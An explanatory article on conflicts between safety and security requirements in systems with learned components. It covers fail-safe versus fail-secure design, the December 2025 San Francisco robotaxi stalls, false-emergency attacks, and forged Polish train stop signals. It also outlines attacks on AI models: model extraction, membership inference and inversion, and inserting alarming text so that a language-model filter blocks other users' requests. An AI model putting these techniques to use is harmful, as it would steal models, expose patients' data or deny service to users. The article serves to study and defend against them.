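# Conflicting safety and security requirements in systems that use machine learning, and how they are resolved

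## Safety requirements, security requirements and what makes them conflict

A safety requirement is a demand that a system not cause unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment. A security requirement is a demand that the system and its data withstand deliberate misuse, including theft and disclosure. A team can often meet both, but sometimes meeting one makes the other harder to meet. A standard example is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but can trap people inside during a fire.

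*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021), a survey of fourteen modeling methods, calls the door the classical example of conflicting safety and security requirements and uses it as the running case. According to the National Research Council (NRC), which publishes Canada's building code, the code's provision on exit doors is meant to limit delays in opening them, because a delay can keep people from reaching a safe place. A bank's security manager would worry instead that the door might open too easily.

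Machine learning causes this conflict to arise in more systems. A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behavior from training on data rather than from written rules, such as the software a car uses to recognize pedestrians or a hospital uses to flag tumors on scans. Doctors may catch more of a tumor detector's mistakes if it shows a confidence score for each answer, but those scores also help a competitor build a copy. Keeping the model secret is a security requirement, and so is protecting the privacy of the patients whose scans were used to train it.

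### Hazards, threats, requirements and measures

People usually distinguish safety from security by the source of the risk. Safety deals with hazards, which can cause harm without anyone intending it, such as a fire or a worn brake, while security deals with threats, which are possible deliberate acts, such as burglary or the theft of a model. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. It defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, so that the system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability. Not everyone follows this usage, and the paper notes that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter.

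The same sentence in a specification can therefore be a safety requirement or a security requirement. "Only a nurse may change the pump's dose" guards against both a confused visitor and a poisoner. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of the requirements in benchmarks for AI agents, also concludes that the label depends on the source of risk one has in mind and cannot be determined from the wording. Outcomes overlap as well. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn, lists deliberate attacks on inputs, data or models alongside sensor faults as causes of physical risk. A hacker who makes a robot arm strike and injure a worker causes both a security breach and a safety loss.

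Whether a clash is between requirements or between measures also matters. *TOMSAC* (Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues, 2024), a method for managing such trade-offs in cars, treats requirements as strategies that do not depend on the design, and measures as what engineers build into the vehicle or its surroundings to carry them out. A requirement on a learned component may be numerical. For example, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives a method for calculating how well a neural network must detect runway signs for an aircraft's emergency braking system to meet its safety objectives.

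A building's door must let people inside get out quickly and keep strangers out. These requirements are compatible, but leaving the door unlocked to meet the first conflicts with locking it to meet the second. A door that opens with a push bar from inside and only with a key from outside meets both requirements. A lock that releases when the fire alarm sounds also lets people out, but Kolb and colleagues note that attackers can set off the alarm to release it.

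### Four ways in which safety and security can relate

In 2010, Ludovic Piètre-Cambacédès, writing in French, distinguished four relations between safety and security. *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015) brought them to English readers, and later work has largely kept them.

| Relation | Meaning | Example with a learned component |
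|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | One side can only hold if the other does | A self-driving car cannot be safe if a stranger can take over its steering remotely |
| Mutual reinforcement | Meeting one side helps the other | Training a sign detector to tolerate small changes in an image helps against dirt and against stickers that someone put there on purpose |
| Antagonism | Meeting one side makes the other harder to meet | A tumor detector that shows its confidence helps doctors and also helps people who want to copy it |
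| Independence | Neither side affects the other | A second, identical copy of a detector guards against a broken chip, while a trick image fools both copies as easily as one |

Conditional dependency is the least controversial of the four. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) as incomplete and unconvincing if it leaves out security.

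Antagonism is harder to define than the door example suggests. Kolb and colleagues define it strictly: two unwanted events are antagonistic with respect to a third if at least one of them always follows, whether or not the third occurs. They apply this definition to "locked in during fire" and "attacker walks through door", with "door unlocked" as the third event. Read literally, the definition excludes this example, because on a night with no fire and no attacker, neither unwanted event happens, whether the door is locked or unlocked.

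A second version, which they give for Bayesian networks (diagrams of how the probability of one thing depends on another), fits better. Let L mean that the door is locked, F that people are trapped in a fire, and B that a burglar walks in. The two sides are antagonistic if

P(F | L) > P(F | not L) and P(B | not L) > P(B | L).

Suppose the chance of a fire on a given night is f, the chance that a burglar tries the door is b, and the lock always holds. Locking the door then raises the probability of F from 0 to f and lowers the probability of B from b to 0. The antagonism exists whenever both f and b are above zero, but how much it matters depends on their size and on how bad each loss would be. This version also works for measures that come in degrees, such as the number of decimal places a user sees in a confidence score.

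The four relations hold between requirements or measures. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues add two between failures and attacks, in which a safety failure either enables an attack or blocks one. For example, if the face-recognition lock on a laboratory door stops working and staff prop the door open for safety, the failure can enable a theft, whereas a lock that jams shut can prevent it.

### A published definition of conflict, and what it leaves out

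*Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (IEC PAS 63325, 2020), a specification for the control systems of factories and plants, defines the word "conflict". The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it on 8 December 2020 as a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less consensus than a full standard and may remain in force for four years at most. IEC withdrew it on 1 January 2025, which may have more to do with that limit than with a change in IEC's views.

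Under the definition, a conflict exists when safety measures and security countermeasures are not coordinated and at least one safety measure "cannot achieve its required target performance". For example, a locked fire exit is a conflict if whoever chose the lock did not coordinate with whoever planned the evacuation, and people now get out too late.

A safety measure can also weaken security. *Addressing Safety and Security Contradictions in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sun, Mohan and colleagues, 2009) describes a European luxury car that thieves stole unusually often. Its doors unlocked after a rollover so that people could escape, and the car detected a rollover by the weight on its roof, so a thief could unlock it by jumping on the roof. The story names no manufacturer and is an anecdote rather than a documented incident, but it illustrates the gap well. Because no safety measure missed its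 target, there is no conflict under the IEC definition, even though the safety measure helped thieves steal the car.

The document's definition of conflict requires a safety measure to miss its target, so it excludes the release mechanism, which met its target. This is true even though the same document defines safety broadly, as freedom from unacceptable risk, whether the risk comes from an accident or an attack. The omission matters because conflicts of this kind are well known. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of design patterns for safety-critical systems, cites three earlier works for the finding that unwanted interactions occur in both directions, so safety measures can also create security vulnerabilities.

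Because the definition refers to "coordination", it also implies that a conflict is over once the teams have coordinated, even if the safety problem remains. For example, the two teams might meet, agree that their door cannot meet both requirements, and knowingly accept a slower evacuation. People would still get out later than they should.

The one-sidedness may have a practical cause. Menon and Vidalis (2021), in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, observe that safety standards assign integrity levels to components, which set how rigorously engineers must develop them, while security rules rarely do the same. IEC 62443, a series on industrial security that grades protection in levels, is an exception. Security therefore often lacks an agreed target that a system could fail to meet. The IEC definition also applies only within its own document. The antagonism relation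 is more useful for learned components because it covers a stolen model or a leaked patient record as well as a late evacuation.

### Contradiction, competition and disagreement

People use the word "conflict" for situations that call for quite different remedies. The narrowest meaning is logical contradiction. *Contradictions Identification of Safety and Security Requirements for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sun, Ding et al., 2023) defines this as two requirements that must hold at the same time but either impose conflicting actions or states on the same object or demand the same actions in different orders. In its example, a cyberattack has disabled a chemical plant's reactor and data center. Safety requires that maintenance staff get the plant's operating data as quickly as possible, but security requires that nobody get the data without authorization, and the data center can no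 longer verify who is asking. The requirements can also conflict over the order of actions. A safety engineer would halt the reactor before disconnecting it from the internet, while a security engineer might disconnect it first to protect the data.

The phrase "at the same time" matters because two requirements may contradict each other only in some circumstances. On an ordinary day, the data center can check identities and meet both access requirements. They conflict only in the emergency. When two requirements have separate triggers that come from different sources of risk, the method relies on people to judge whether both could be active at once. A team can therefore write a contradiction into a specification and not notice it for years.

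*From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2025) works through an example of car brakes and distinguishes requirements that are impossible to satisfy together from security features that compromise a safety requirement. Competition for time or computing power usually produces the second kind of conflict. A car's control computers communicate over the CAN bus, a network its designers built for reliability and without security in mind. Engineers can protect the brakes from forged messages by adding a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute. The bus has little bandwidth and its messages are short, so these codes tend to be lightweight, which Sabaliauskaite and colleagues see as an early trade-off between safety and security.

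Menon and Vidalis describe a similar conflict over execution time. Attackers can sometimes recover a secret key by measuring how long encryption takes, and adding a random delay spoils the measurement. But safety engineers need to know the longest time a program can take, so random delays concern them. Learned components have the same problem. If a car has 50 milliseconds to find a pedestrian in an image, any check of that image for tampering uses some of that time. In these cases no requirement rules out another, and a faster processor or a higher-bandwidth network would ease the conflict but cost more.

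Some conflicts arise because the parties disagree about whose loss counts, and no processor can resolve those. Menon and Vidalis explain that United Kingdom law requires operators to reduce safety risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Operators must take a measure that reduces risk unless they can show that it would be out of proportion to the reduction. For security, an organization decides for itself, within the law, how much risk it is willing to accept. This contrast is a little weaker than Menon and Vidalis's table suggests. The table lists no explicit requirement of proportionality for security, but their text cites a duty on operators of essential services to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures. Safety and security still differ in who decides how much risk is acceptable. When a hospital uses a vendor's tumor detector, three parties may want different settings even if they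 agree on every technical fact, because a missed tumor harms the patient, a copied model harms the vendor, and a leaked scan harms someone whose treatment ended years ago.

### What machine learning adds

Unlike ordinary software, a learned component contains a model that an attacker can steal, and one way to steal it is through its normal answers. In model extraction, the attacker uses a model's answers to queries to build a copy of it or recover its parameters. To build a copy, the attacker sends inputs, records the outputs and trains a new model on the pairs. This does not require breaking into a server, and each query may look like one from a paying customer. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) reports a distinction by Glukhov and colleagues between security adversaries, who attack a model directly through its prompts, and inferential adversaries, who use what they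 can infer from its responses. Defenses against inferential adversaries make the model less useful. This conflicts with safety because the person at risk often needs the answer to be as informative as possible.

The training data can leak as well. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model fits its data, can retain traces of individual records. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that a neighbor's record was used would reveal the neighbor's diagnosis. Model inversion reconstructs private input or training data from what the model or its explanations reveal. A company that deletes its training database may therefore still hold, and give to customers, a model file from which someone could recover part of the data. Lin and colleagues place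 extraction, membership inference and inversion all under AI security. They also note a tension with safety, since transparency that helps engineers debug a system might show attackers where it is weak.

Failures can also be hard to tell from attacks. Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, catches accidental errors but doesn't protect against deliberate changes, because an attacker can recompute it. To detect those, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Images from a street have no such code. If a sign detector reads a stop sign as a speed limit, the cause may be mud or a sticker designed to fool it, and in either case the software has run normally and logged no error.

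The distinction also determines what a test result means. Suppose a detector misreads one image in 10,000. If images arrive by chance, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and a safety engineer can use that figure. But an attacker who finds one of the failing images can show it to the detector every time, so the failure rate against that attacker is close to 1. The runway-sign method in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* uses failure rates for images that arrive by chance, and the paper leaves extending the method to robustness for later work.

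Diagnosing an incident afterwards is difficult even without machine learning. *Probabilistic Event Graph to Model Safety and Security for Diagnosis Purposes*, which concerns industrial control systems, notes that most event models cover only accidents or only attacks. An operator who cannot tell whether an accident or an attack is under way does not know whether to follow the safety or the security procedure.

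### Where conflicts arise in a system's life

Menon and Vidalis sort the common areas of conflict by the phase in which engineers meet them. The table gives a selection.

| Phase | What safety engineers want | What security engineers want |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Several different systems for the same job, so that no single fault is fatal | Allowance for an attacker who chooses targets, which weakens that protection |
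| Development | Development tools that change as little as possible | Regular patches to those tools |
| Design | Simple communications with predictable timing | Encryption, sometimes with random delays |
| Operation and maintenance | Fresh validation after each change, and gradual loss of function in a failure | Quick patches, and isolation or shutdown of a compromised system |
| Risk assessment | Fixed system boundaries, and failure rates from past data | Boundaries and likelihoods that shift with what attackers know and want |

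The taxonomy is a guide to where conflicts may arise. According to the paper, an entry does not mean that a given system will have the conflict, and a case study is left to future work. Some entries describe a difference between safety and security more than a clash. For instance, accidents are usually obvious while a breach can go unseen for a long time, but this does not force a choice between a safety requirement and a security requirement.

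Existing safety standards do not recommend AI for the most critical systems, but the monitoring tools that security guidance recommends for national infrastructure rely on it. A plant may therefore need a learned component to follow the security guidance and have trouble justifying it under the safety standards. Patching can also create a conflict. When researchers publish a new way to fool a detector, the security team will want a retrained model in service within days. But retraining can change the detector's outputs on inputs unrelated to the attack, so the safety team has to validate it again. Lin and colleagues describe how this can become a cycle, in which a fix for one flaw introduces another that the next attacker uses.

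Safety engineers commonly calculate risk as likelihood times consequence and treat the two factors as independent. Lightning, for example, is no more likely to strike a warehouse that holds valuable goods. But an attacker may try harder when more is at stake, so a larger consequence can raise the likelihood of an attack, and estimating the two factors separately can then underestimate the risk.

The sharpest conflicts in the taxonomy arise during operation, after something has gone wrong. Safety engineers share reports of accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them, whereas sharing details of an open vulnerability can help attackers exploit every other system that has it. A security team may let an attack run for a while to learn about the attacker or to protect more valuable assets elsewhere, but a safety team gains nothing by letting harm continue. Security staff would also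 isolate a compromised component at once, even though the rest of the system may depend on it. If a car's pedestrian detector starts to produce strange outputs on a busy street, isolating it protects the car's other computers but leaves the car unable to detect pedestrians.

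## Fail-safe and fail-secure behavior when a learned component fails or is attacked

When part of a system breaks, safety and security can require opposite responses. A fail-safe system goes to the state that does the least physical harm, while a fail-secure system goes to the state that keeps unauthorized people out or data protected. For example, a chemical plant might have a gate that rises when a camera recognizes a truck's license plate. If the camera breaks, a fail-safe gate rises so that fire engines can get in, while a fail-secure gate stays down to keep intruders out, which also blocks fire engines.

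Definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reflect this trade-off between safety and security. NIST defines *fail safe* as ending a system's functions in a way that prevents damage to specified data, property and life, although the failure "still might cause a security compromise". It defines *fail secure* as ending them in a way that preserves the secure state, although the failure may still damage something.

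Both definitions assume that the system can end its functions, but an aircraft in flight cannot. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, usually because it has backup components. For example, an airliner can carry three copies of its navigation system and compare their outputs, so that it can still navigate if one copy breaks. A system in degraded mode keeps working but does less, as when a car with a broken camera drives slowly and relies on its other sensors. NIST has a similar entry for *fail soft*, in which a system selectively ends non-essential functions that the failure affects.

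SAE International, an engineering society, defines a "minimal risk condition" for self-driving cars in J3016, its document on the levels of driving automation. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) explains that this is roughly where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, when a trip cannot or should not continue. A level 3 car can rely on a human driver to take over, but at level 4, the level robotaxis aim for, the automated driving system has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

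### The argument for stopping

The usual advice is to stop a machine when its safety is in doubt. This assumes that a safe state exists, that the system can detect when to enter it, and that entering it harms nobody. An industrial saw in a fenced cell meets all three conditions. A stopped blade cannot cut anyone, a switch on the cell door detects when someone enters, and the factory loses only a few minutes of work.

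Stopping is less certain to be safe when a machine holds things up or moves among people. The survey *Physical AI* gives the example of a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride and falls over. It also describes three kinds of stop in IEC 60204-1, a machinery standard. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and category 2 halts it with the power still on. Emergency stops generally have to be category 0 or 1. But cutting the power can make a robot drop what it is carrying, so the standard allows exceptions where keeping the power on prevents further hazards. Engineers therefore have to work out which stop is safe for each machine, and sometimes for each moment of its work.

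### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a person to confirm the safest choice. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage also caused a spike in these requests. The resulting backlog left some taxis waiting on streets that were already jammed.

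According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. If SFCTA's figure comes from the same data, it may count stops rather than cars, and one car can stop several times. Dividing 1,600 by 7,000 would not give a failure rate, because a car may have stopped for another reason, such as a jam ahead. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

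The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, gives a milder account, in which the cars ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot. This is hard to reconcile with 63 manual retrievals. SFCTA's account is more detailed and draws on a hearing at which both Waymo and the fire department answered questions, so it deserves more weight.

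It is reasonable for a single car at an intersection to wait for a person's advice, and safe as long as the advice comes quickly. The outage delayed advice to the whole fleet at once. *Physical AI* notes that a robot which relies on human takeover needs a limit on the delay, and a safe way to wait if the delay may exceed its safety margin. Waymo's cars had no safe way to wait when they were stopped in a traffic lane. Emergency staff could not resolve the problem quickly by telephone either, and in one case they spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

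In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. A system that handles each car separately would struggle to do this. Smith also speculates about a worse outage that took down all wireless communication, which would have left the cars without any remote help.

### Whether a stopped car has reached a safe state

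J3016 leaves unclear whether a car stopped in an intersection has reached a minimal risk condition, because its definition lets the condition vary with the type and extent of the system's failure. Stanford CIS objects that this makes the definition of level 4 circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach under the circumstances, every system reaches it, including one that can only stop in its own lane.

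The proposed remedy distinguishes an attainable condition from an expected one. The attainable condition is the best the automated driving system can do, given its own defects. The expected condition depends only on the road and the rest of the vehicle, not on those defects. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car cannot reach the shoulder whatever its software does, so stopping in the lane meets both standards. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the system can do, but the expected condition is still stopping on the shoulder, so the system has failed to meet it.

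By this test many of the stops in San Francisco were probably failures. The cars were intact, and thousands of successful crossings show that at least some of the dark intersections were passable. Smith similarly concludes that a car is arguably a level 3 system rather than a level 4 one if it simply pauses in an active lane while it waits for help, in a way a human driver would not.

The gap in the definition affects what regulators learn. According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on United Nations rules for automated driving, the rules do not require a report when a vehicle reaches its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place. Under California regulations that took effect in April 2026, companies must report each "vehicle immobilization", meaning a stop in an active lane after which a person has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The report must state how long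 the stop lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at the same time. Previously, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) knew of such stops only from social media and the news. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

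Waymo's remedy was to make its cars stop less. In a regional outage, it can now notify the whole fleet so that cars at dark signals do not need to contact remote staff. This moves the cars from fail-safe toward fail-operational behavior, but only for a kind of emergency Waymo has already met. In July 2026, robotaxis idling in holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Philip Koopman, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued after the blackout that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San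 Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes him calling regulators "derelict" if they do not.

### False emergencies

Nobody attacked the robotaxis during the outage, but an attacker can deliberately cause a similar problem by making a system respond to an emergency that does not exist. Mosenia (2017), in *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things*, calls this DISASTER, short for "dedicated intelligent security attacks against sensor-triggered emergency responses". It exploits a working safety mechanism, whereas earlier attacks on safety mechanisms mostly tried to disable them. The Stuxnet worm, for example, faked sensor signals in industrial plants so that no emergency response would start.

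Such attacks are possible partly because engineers usually put safety before security when they cannot have both, as with the lock that a fire alarm releases. Some home systems do the opposite and lock the main entrances during a burglary to trap the thief, so an attacker who fakes a burglary might confine the residents. If a building has both responses, the attacker can choose whether it fails safe or fails secure.

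Mosenia reviewed 70 commercial sensors from ten manufacturers and found at least one weakness in how each of them communicates. In a closer test of six home sensors (three smoke detectors, two motion detectors and a door sensor), the base stations of all six accepted false signals, in one case from more than 100 meters away. The harm from a false signal depends on how the system responds. Stopping an insulin pump that is working properly can leave a patient with dangerously high blood sugar. Shutting down one unit of an average oil refinery on the US Gulf Coast costs $68,000 a day, according to a figure Mosenia cites.

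Repeated false alarms can also gradually make people trust the system less. A burglar who sets off an alarm several times in an hour may convince the residents that it is faulty, and they may switch it off, which achieves the aim of the older attacks.

An unnecessary emergency stop can endanger a patient during robotic surgery. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes the Raven II, a research robot that a surgeon operates from a distance. Its software sends a regular signal to a separate safety processor, which puts the robot into emergency stop immediately if the signal is lost. A stopped robot can't make a wrong cut, so this protects the patient if the software crashes. But *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015) reports experiments in which researchers triggered the emergency stop remotely. An attacker who can repeat the stop can keep the surgeon from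 finishing an operation that the patient needs completed.

Neither the home sensors nor the Raven II's emergency stop depended on a learned component. When a system does, an attacker may not need network access, because the component takes its input from the surroundings, which anyone nearby can change. *Physical AI* describes tests of attacks on models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. Most of the attacks caused untargeted failures or froze the robot's actions rather than making it do what the attacker chose. This suggests that such a robot is easier to halt than to steer, though freezing does not necessarily mean that a safety mechanism stepped in.

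A monitor typically raises an alarm when some measure of risk crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real faults but also produces more false alarms. Combining monitors that measure different things can reduce both missed faults and false alarms. Sentinel, a system covered in *Physical AI*, checks both for erratic movements and for whether the task is progressing, and it catches 18% more failures than either check alone. Mosenia points out that an attacker can use a single vulnerable detector to trigger a fire system that relies only on smoke detectors, but would have to fake both smoke and heat if the system also measured heat.

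### Stopping a car on purpose

People can make a driverless car stop without creating a false signal that it could detect. In July 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel protested against robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on the cars' hoods. KQED describes two people setting a cone on a driverless car, which sat immobile as its side lights began to flash orange. The cone was real, and the car had no fault. The campaign's video told people to make sure that the car was empty (Fortune, 2023), so the activists had noticed that stopping a car could harm someone inside.

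A stopped robotaxi can obstruct others even when it is empty. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by robotaxis that year, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). Some described cars that had stopped on the route to an emergency or at the entrance to a fire station. The reports cover robotaxis in general, not specifically those that protesters immobilized with cones, but a car immobilized that way can also block a fire engine.

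A car with a passenger is a harder case. Suppose two people step in front of a robotaxi at night to harass the person inside. The pedestrian detector works perfectly and the car stops, as it should. A human driver might reverse, edge around them or sound the horn, and they could not be sure which, but they can be sure that the robotaxi will stay stopped. Making the car stop more reliably for pedestrians therefore also makes it easier for anyone to trap it by putting a person in its path.

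The requirements not to hit people and to protect the passenger from deliberate harm conflict here, and better pedestrian recognition does not help. A company can let remote staff move the car out along another route or call the police. Both take time, as the outage showed, and if the car moves on command, the company must also decide who may give the command.

### Whether to stop when an alarm sounds

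An invented example shows how an attacker changes the best response to an alarm. Suppose that a real fault occurs on 0.1% of a robotaxi's trips and always raises the alarm, while false alarms occur on 1% of trips. Driving on with a fault causes 1,000 units of harm on average, because it sometimes ends in a crash. A needless stop causes 5. For simplicity, stopping for a real fault and driving on after a false alarm count as harmless.

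Alarms then sound on 0.011 of trips, and the probability that an alarm is real is

0.001 / 0.011 = 1/11, or about 9%.

The expected harm is 1,000 × 1/11, or about 91, if the car drives on, and 5 × 10/11, or about 4.5, if it stops. The car should therefore stop, even though ten alarms in eleven are false.

Now suppose that an attacker causes the false alarms and chooses where they happen, such as at a railroad crossing or on a street where accomplices are waiting. A needless stop there causes a loss of 500. The probability of a real fault is still 1/11, so the expected loss from driving on is still about 91. The expected loss from stopping is now 500 × 10/11, or about 455, so driving on is better.

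Stopping and driving on are equally good when a needless stop costs 100 on average. If a needless stop costs 5 after an ordinary false alarm and 500 after one caused by an attacker, the average reaches about 100 when attackers cause about 19% of false alarms (0.81 × 5 + 0.19 × 500 ≈ 99). Where a needless stop happens matters much more than the number of false alarms. If every needless stop cost 5, false alarms would have to outnumber real ones by 200 to 1 before driving on became better.

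A company that learned of such attacks could tell its cars to ignore the alarm, but attackers would then have no reason to cause false alarms and might give up. The remaining alarms would be ordinary ones, for which the loss is 91 if the car drives on and 4.5 if it stops. Ignoring alarms would also help an attacker who wants the car to keep moving with a real fault, just as the burglar wants the residents to switch off their alarm.

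A degraded mode can ease the conflict between safety and security. Suppose the car can drive slowly to a better place to stop, with a loss of 200 if the fault is real and 10 if it is not. If the probability of a real fault is 1/11, the expected loss is 200/11 + 100/11, or about 27.

| | Drive on | Stop at once | Drive slowly to a better place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary false alarms | 91 | 4.5 | 27 |
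| False alarms where an attacker chooses | 91 | 455 | 27 |

A company that cannot tell an ordinary alarm from an attack can avoid the worst outcome by having the car drive slowly, because the attacker then no longer decides where the car ends up. Driving slowly is not the best response to an ordinary alarm, though, and it works only if the car can still steer safely with the fault and nobody is blocking the road. It would not have helped the passenger whose car two people had stopped.

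### Filters in AI services

The same choices arise for a system that produces only text. Companies that offer language models often use a filter, usually itself a learned component, to try to recognize dangerous requests. If the filter crashes or takes too long, the company can let requests through unchecked or block everything. Blocking everything is fail-secure, and it prevents some harm because a model that gives no answer cannot explain how to make a poison. But it is not always fail-safe. If a clinic is using the model to translate for a patient who is having a severe reaction to a drug, blocking the translation could delay treatment.

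*Physical AI* describes filters that check each command before a robot carries it out and withhold any that are based on out-of-date information. Withholding a command is not enough when a robot arm is already moving, so the filter also needs a fallback that the robot can perform. According to the survey, a model and its filter can also fail together if they share memory, power or scheduling. A text filter that runs on the same servers as its model has the same weakness. If overload made the filter fail and the system responded by blocking everything, the service would be cut off at peak demand.

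An attacker can also exploit a working filter by making it block too much. RoboGuard, which checks plans that a language model makes for a robot, reduced the success rate of attacks from 92.3% to 2.3% in tests where the attackers did not adapt to it, and it preserved performance on safe tasks. Those attacks tried to get harmful plans through the filter, but an attacker might instead try to get harmless plans rejected. One of RoboGuard's rules keeps the robot out of an area where a person is standing, so anyone can close off an area to the robot by standing in it. In a text service, an attacker who can insert alarming words into a document that other people ask the model to summarize may be able to get their requests blocked. As with DISASTER, the attacker benefits from the filter's caution, so a stricter filter makes the attack easier.

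A company can also send a flagged request to a weaker model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026 with safeguards that did this for some requests. The approach resembles what robot engineers call a Simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller hands over to a simpler, verified backup. In both cases the system keeps working but does less. A customer whose harmless chemistry question triggers the filter gets a worse answer instead of none, and an attacker who causes false alarms can lower the quality of the service but cannot shut it off.

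A Simplex backup is useful because engineers have shown from which states it can keep the machine safe, and it must take over before the machine leaves those states. A weaker model is a safe fallback only if it cannot give much dangerous help. The company has to test for this and cannot infer it from lower scores on other tasks. The weaker model also has to be good enough for the people who are switched to it. It might translate the patient's words correctly but get a drug dose wrong, and clinic staff who do not know about the switch have no reason to double-check.

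## Stop commands and remote control without proof of identity

A company that lets people command a stuck robotaxi to move must decide whose commands to accept. A firefighter may need the car moved away from a hydrant at once, while a thief may want it to carry its passenger to an empty street. Requiring proof of identity may stop the thief but also delay the firefighter.

Both people want an override, a command that replaces the machine's decision with a person's. Authentication is checking that a person or device is who or what it claims to be, and authorization is deciding what that person or device may do. A paramedic who proves their identity may still not be authorized to drive the car away. Any check can wrongly refuse a genuine rescuer or accept an impostor. A stricter check accepts fewer impostors but usually refuses more rescuers, because firefighters forget passwords, lose radio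 contact and arrive from neighboring towns with different equipment.

### Why a stop button has no password

The emergency stop button on a factory machine works for anyone who presses it. The person who notices that someone's sleeve has caught in the rollers may be a cleaner or a visitor, and has no time to enter a code. A needless press interrupts production for only a few minutes. The button is also hard to abuse, because a person has to stand beside the machine to press it, it stops only that machine, and people nearby can see who did it. After the button is released, someone usually has to give a separate command to restart the machine, ideally after checking that nobody is still in danger.

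These limits disappear when a radio or network message replaces the button. The sender can be out of sight, reach many machines at once and repeat the message all day. Requiring proof of identity would stop some of this abuse, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the check rejects legitimate senders.

Suppose that ignoring a genuine request to stop a train causes 1,000 units of harm, that a needless stop causes 1, and that nine requests in ten are forged. If the train obeys every request, the expected harm per request is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An identity check that rejects every forgery but also 2% of genuine requests raises the expected harm to 0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 2, even though most requests are forged. The check would reduce harm only if it rejected fewer than 0.9% of genuine requests.

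For a restart, by contrast, obeying a forged request is worse than refusing a genuine one. Refusing a genuine restart causes a delay, counted as a harm of 1, while obeying a forged one may send the train into whatever it stopped for, a harm of 1,000. Even if only one request in a hundred is forged, accepting them all causes an average harm of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 per request, compared with about 0.02 if the same check is used.

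These figures support accepting a stop command from anyone but requiring proof of identity for a restart. This rule assumes that needless stops do little harm, an assumption railways have tested in systems without machine learning.

### Forged stop signals on Polish railways

Polish trains carry radios that apply the emergency brake when they receive a "radio-stop" signal. In late August 2023, unauthorized people sent this signal on several days. According to Notes from Poland (2023), forged signals delayed more than 20 train services in the northwest during one night, and railway staff around the country heard the Russian anthem over their radios. Police then arrested two men, one of them a police officer, in the northeastern city of Białystok. Prosecutors accused both men of stopping trains three times in one morning. Two days later, forged signals stopped 25 trains in four regions by early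 afternoon, according to Reuters.

The stop signal has no encryption or authentication, and instructions for producing it are public. Schneier, in *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains*, quotes an estimate that $30 of radio equipment is enough to send it. Because the senders did not have to break into anything, the Polish cybersecurity website Niebezpiecznik called the incidents pranks rather than cyberattacks, while a deputy interior minister saw an attempt to destabilize the country before an election. The brakes respond in the same way whatever the sender's motive.

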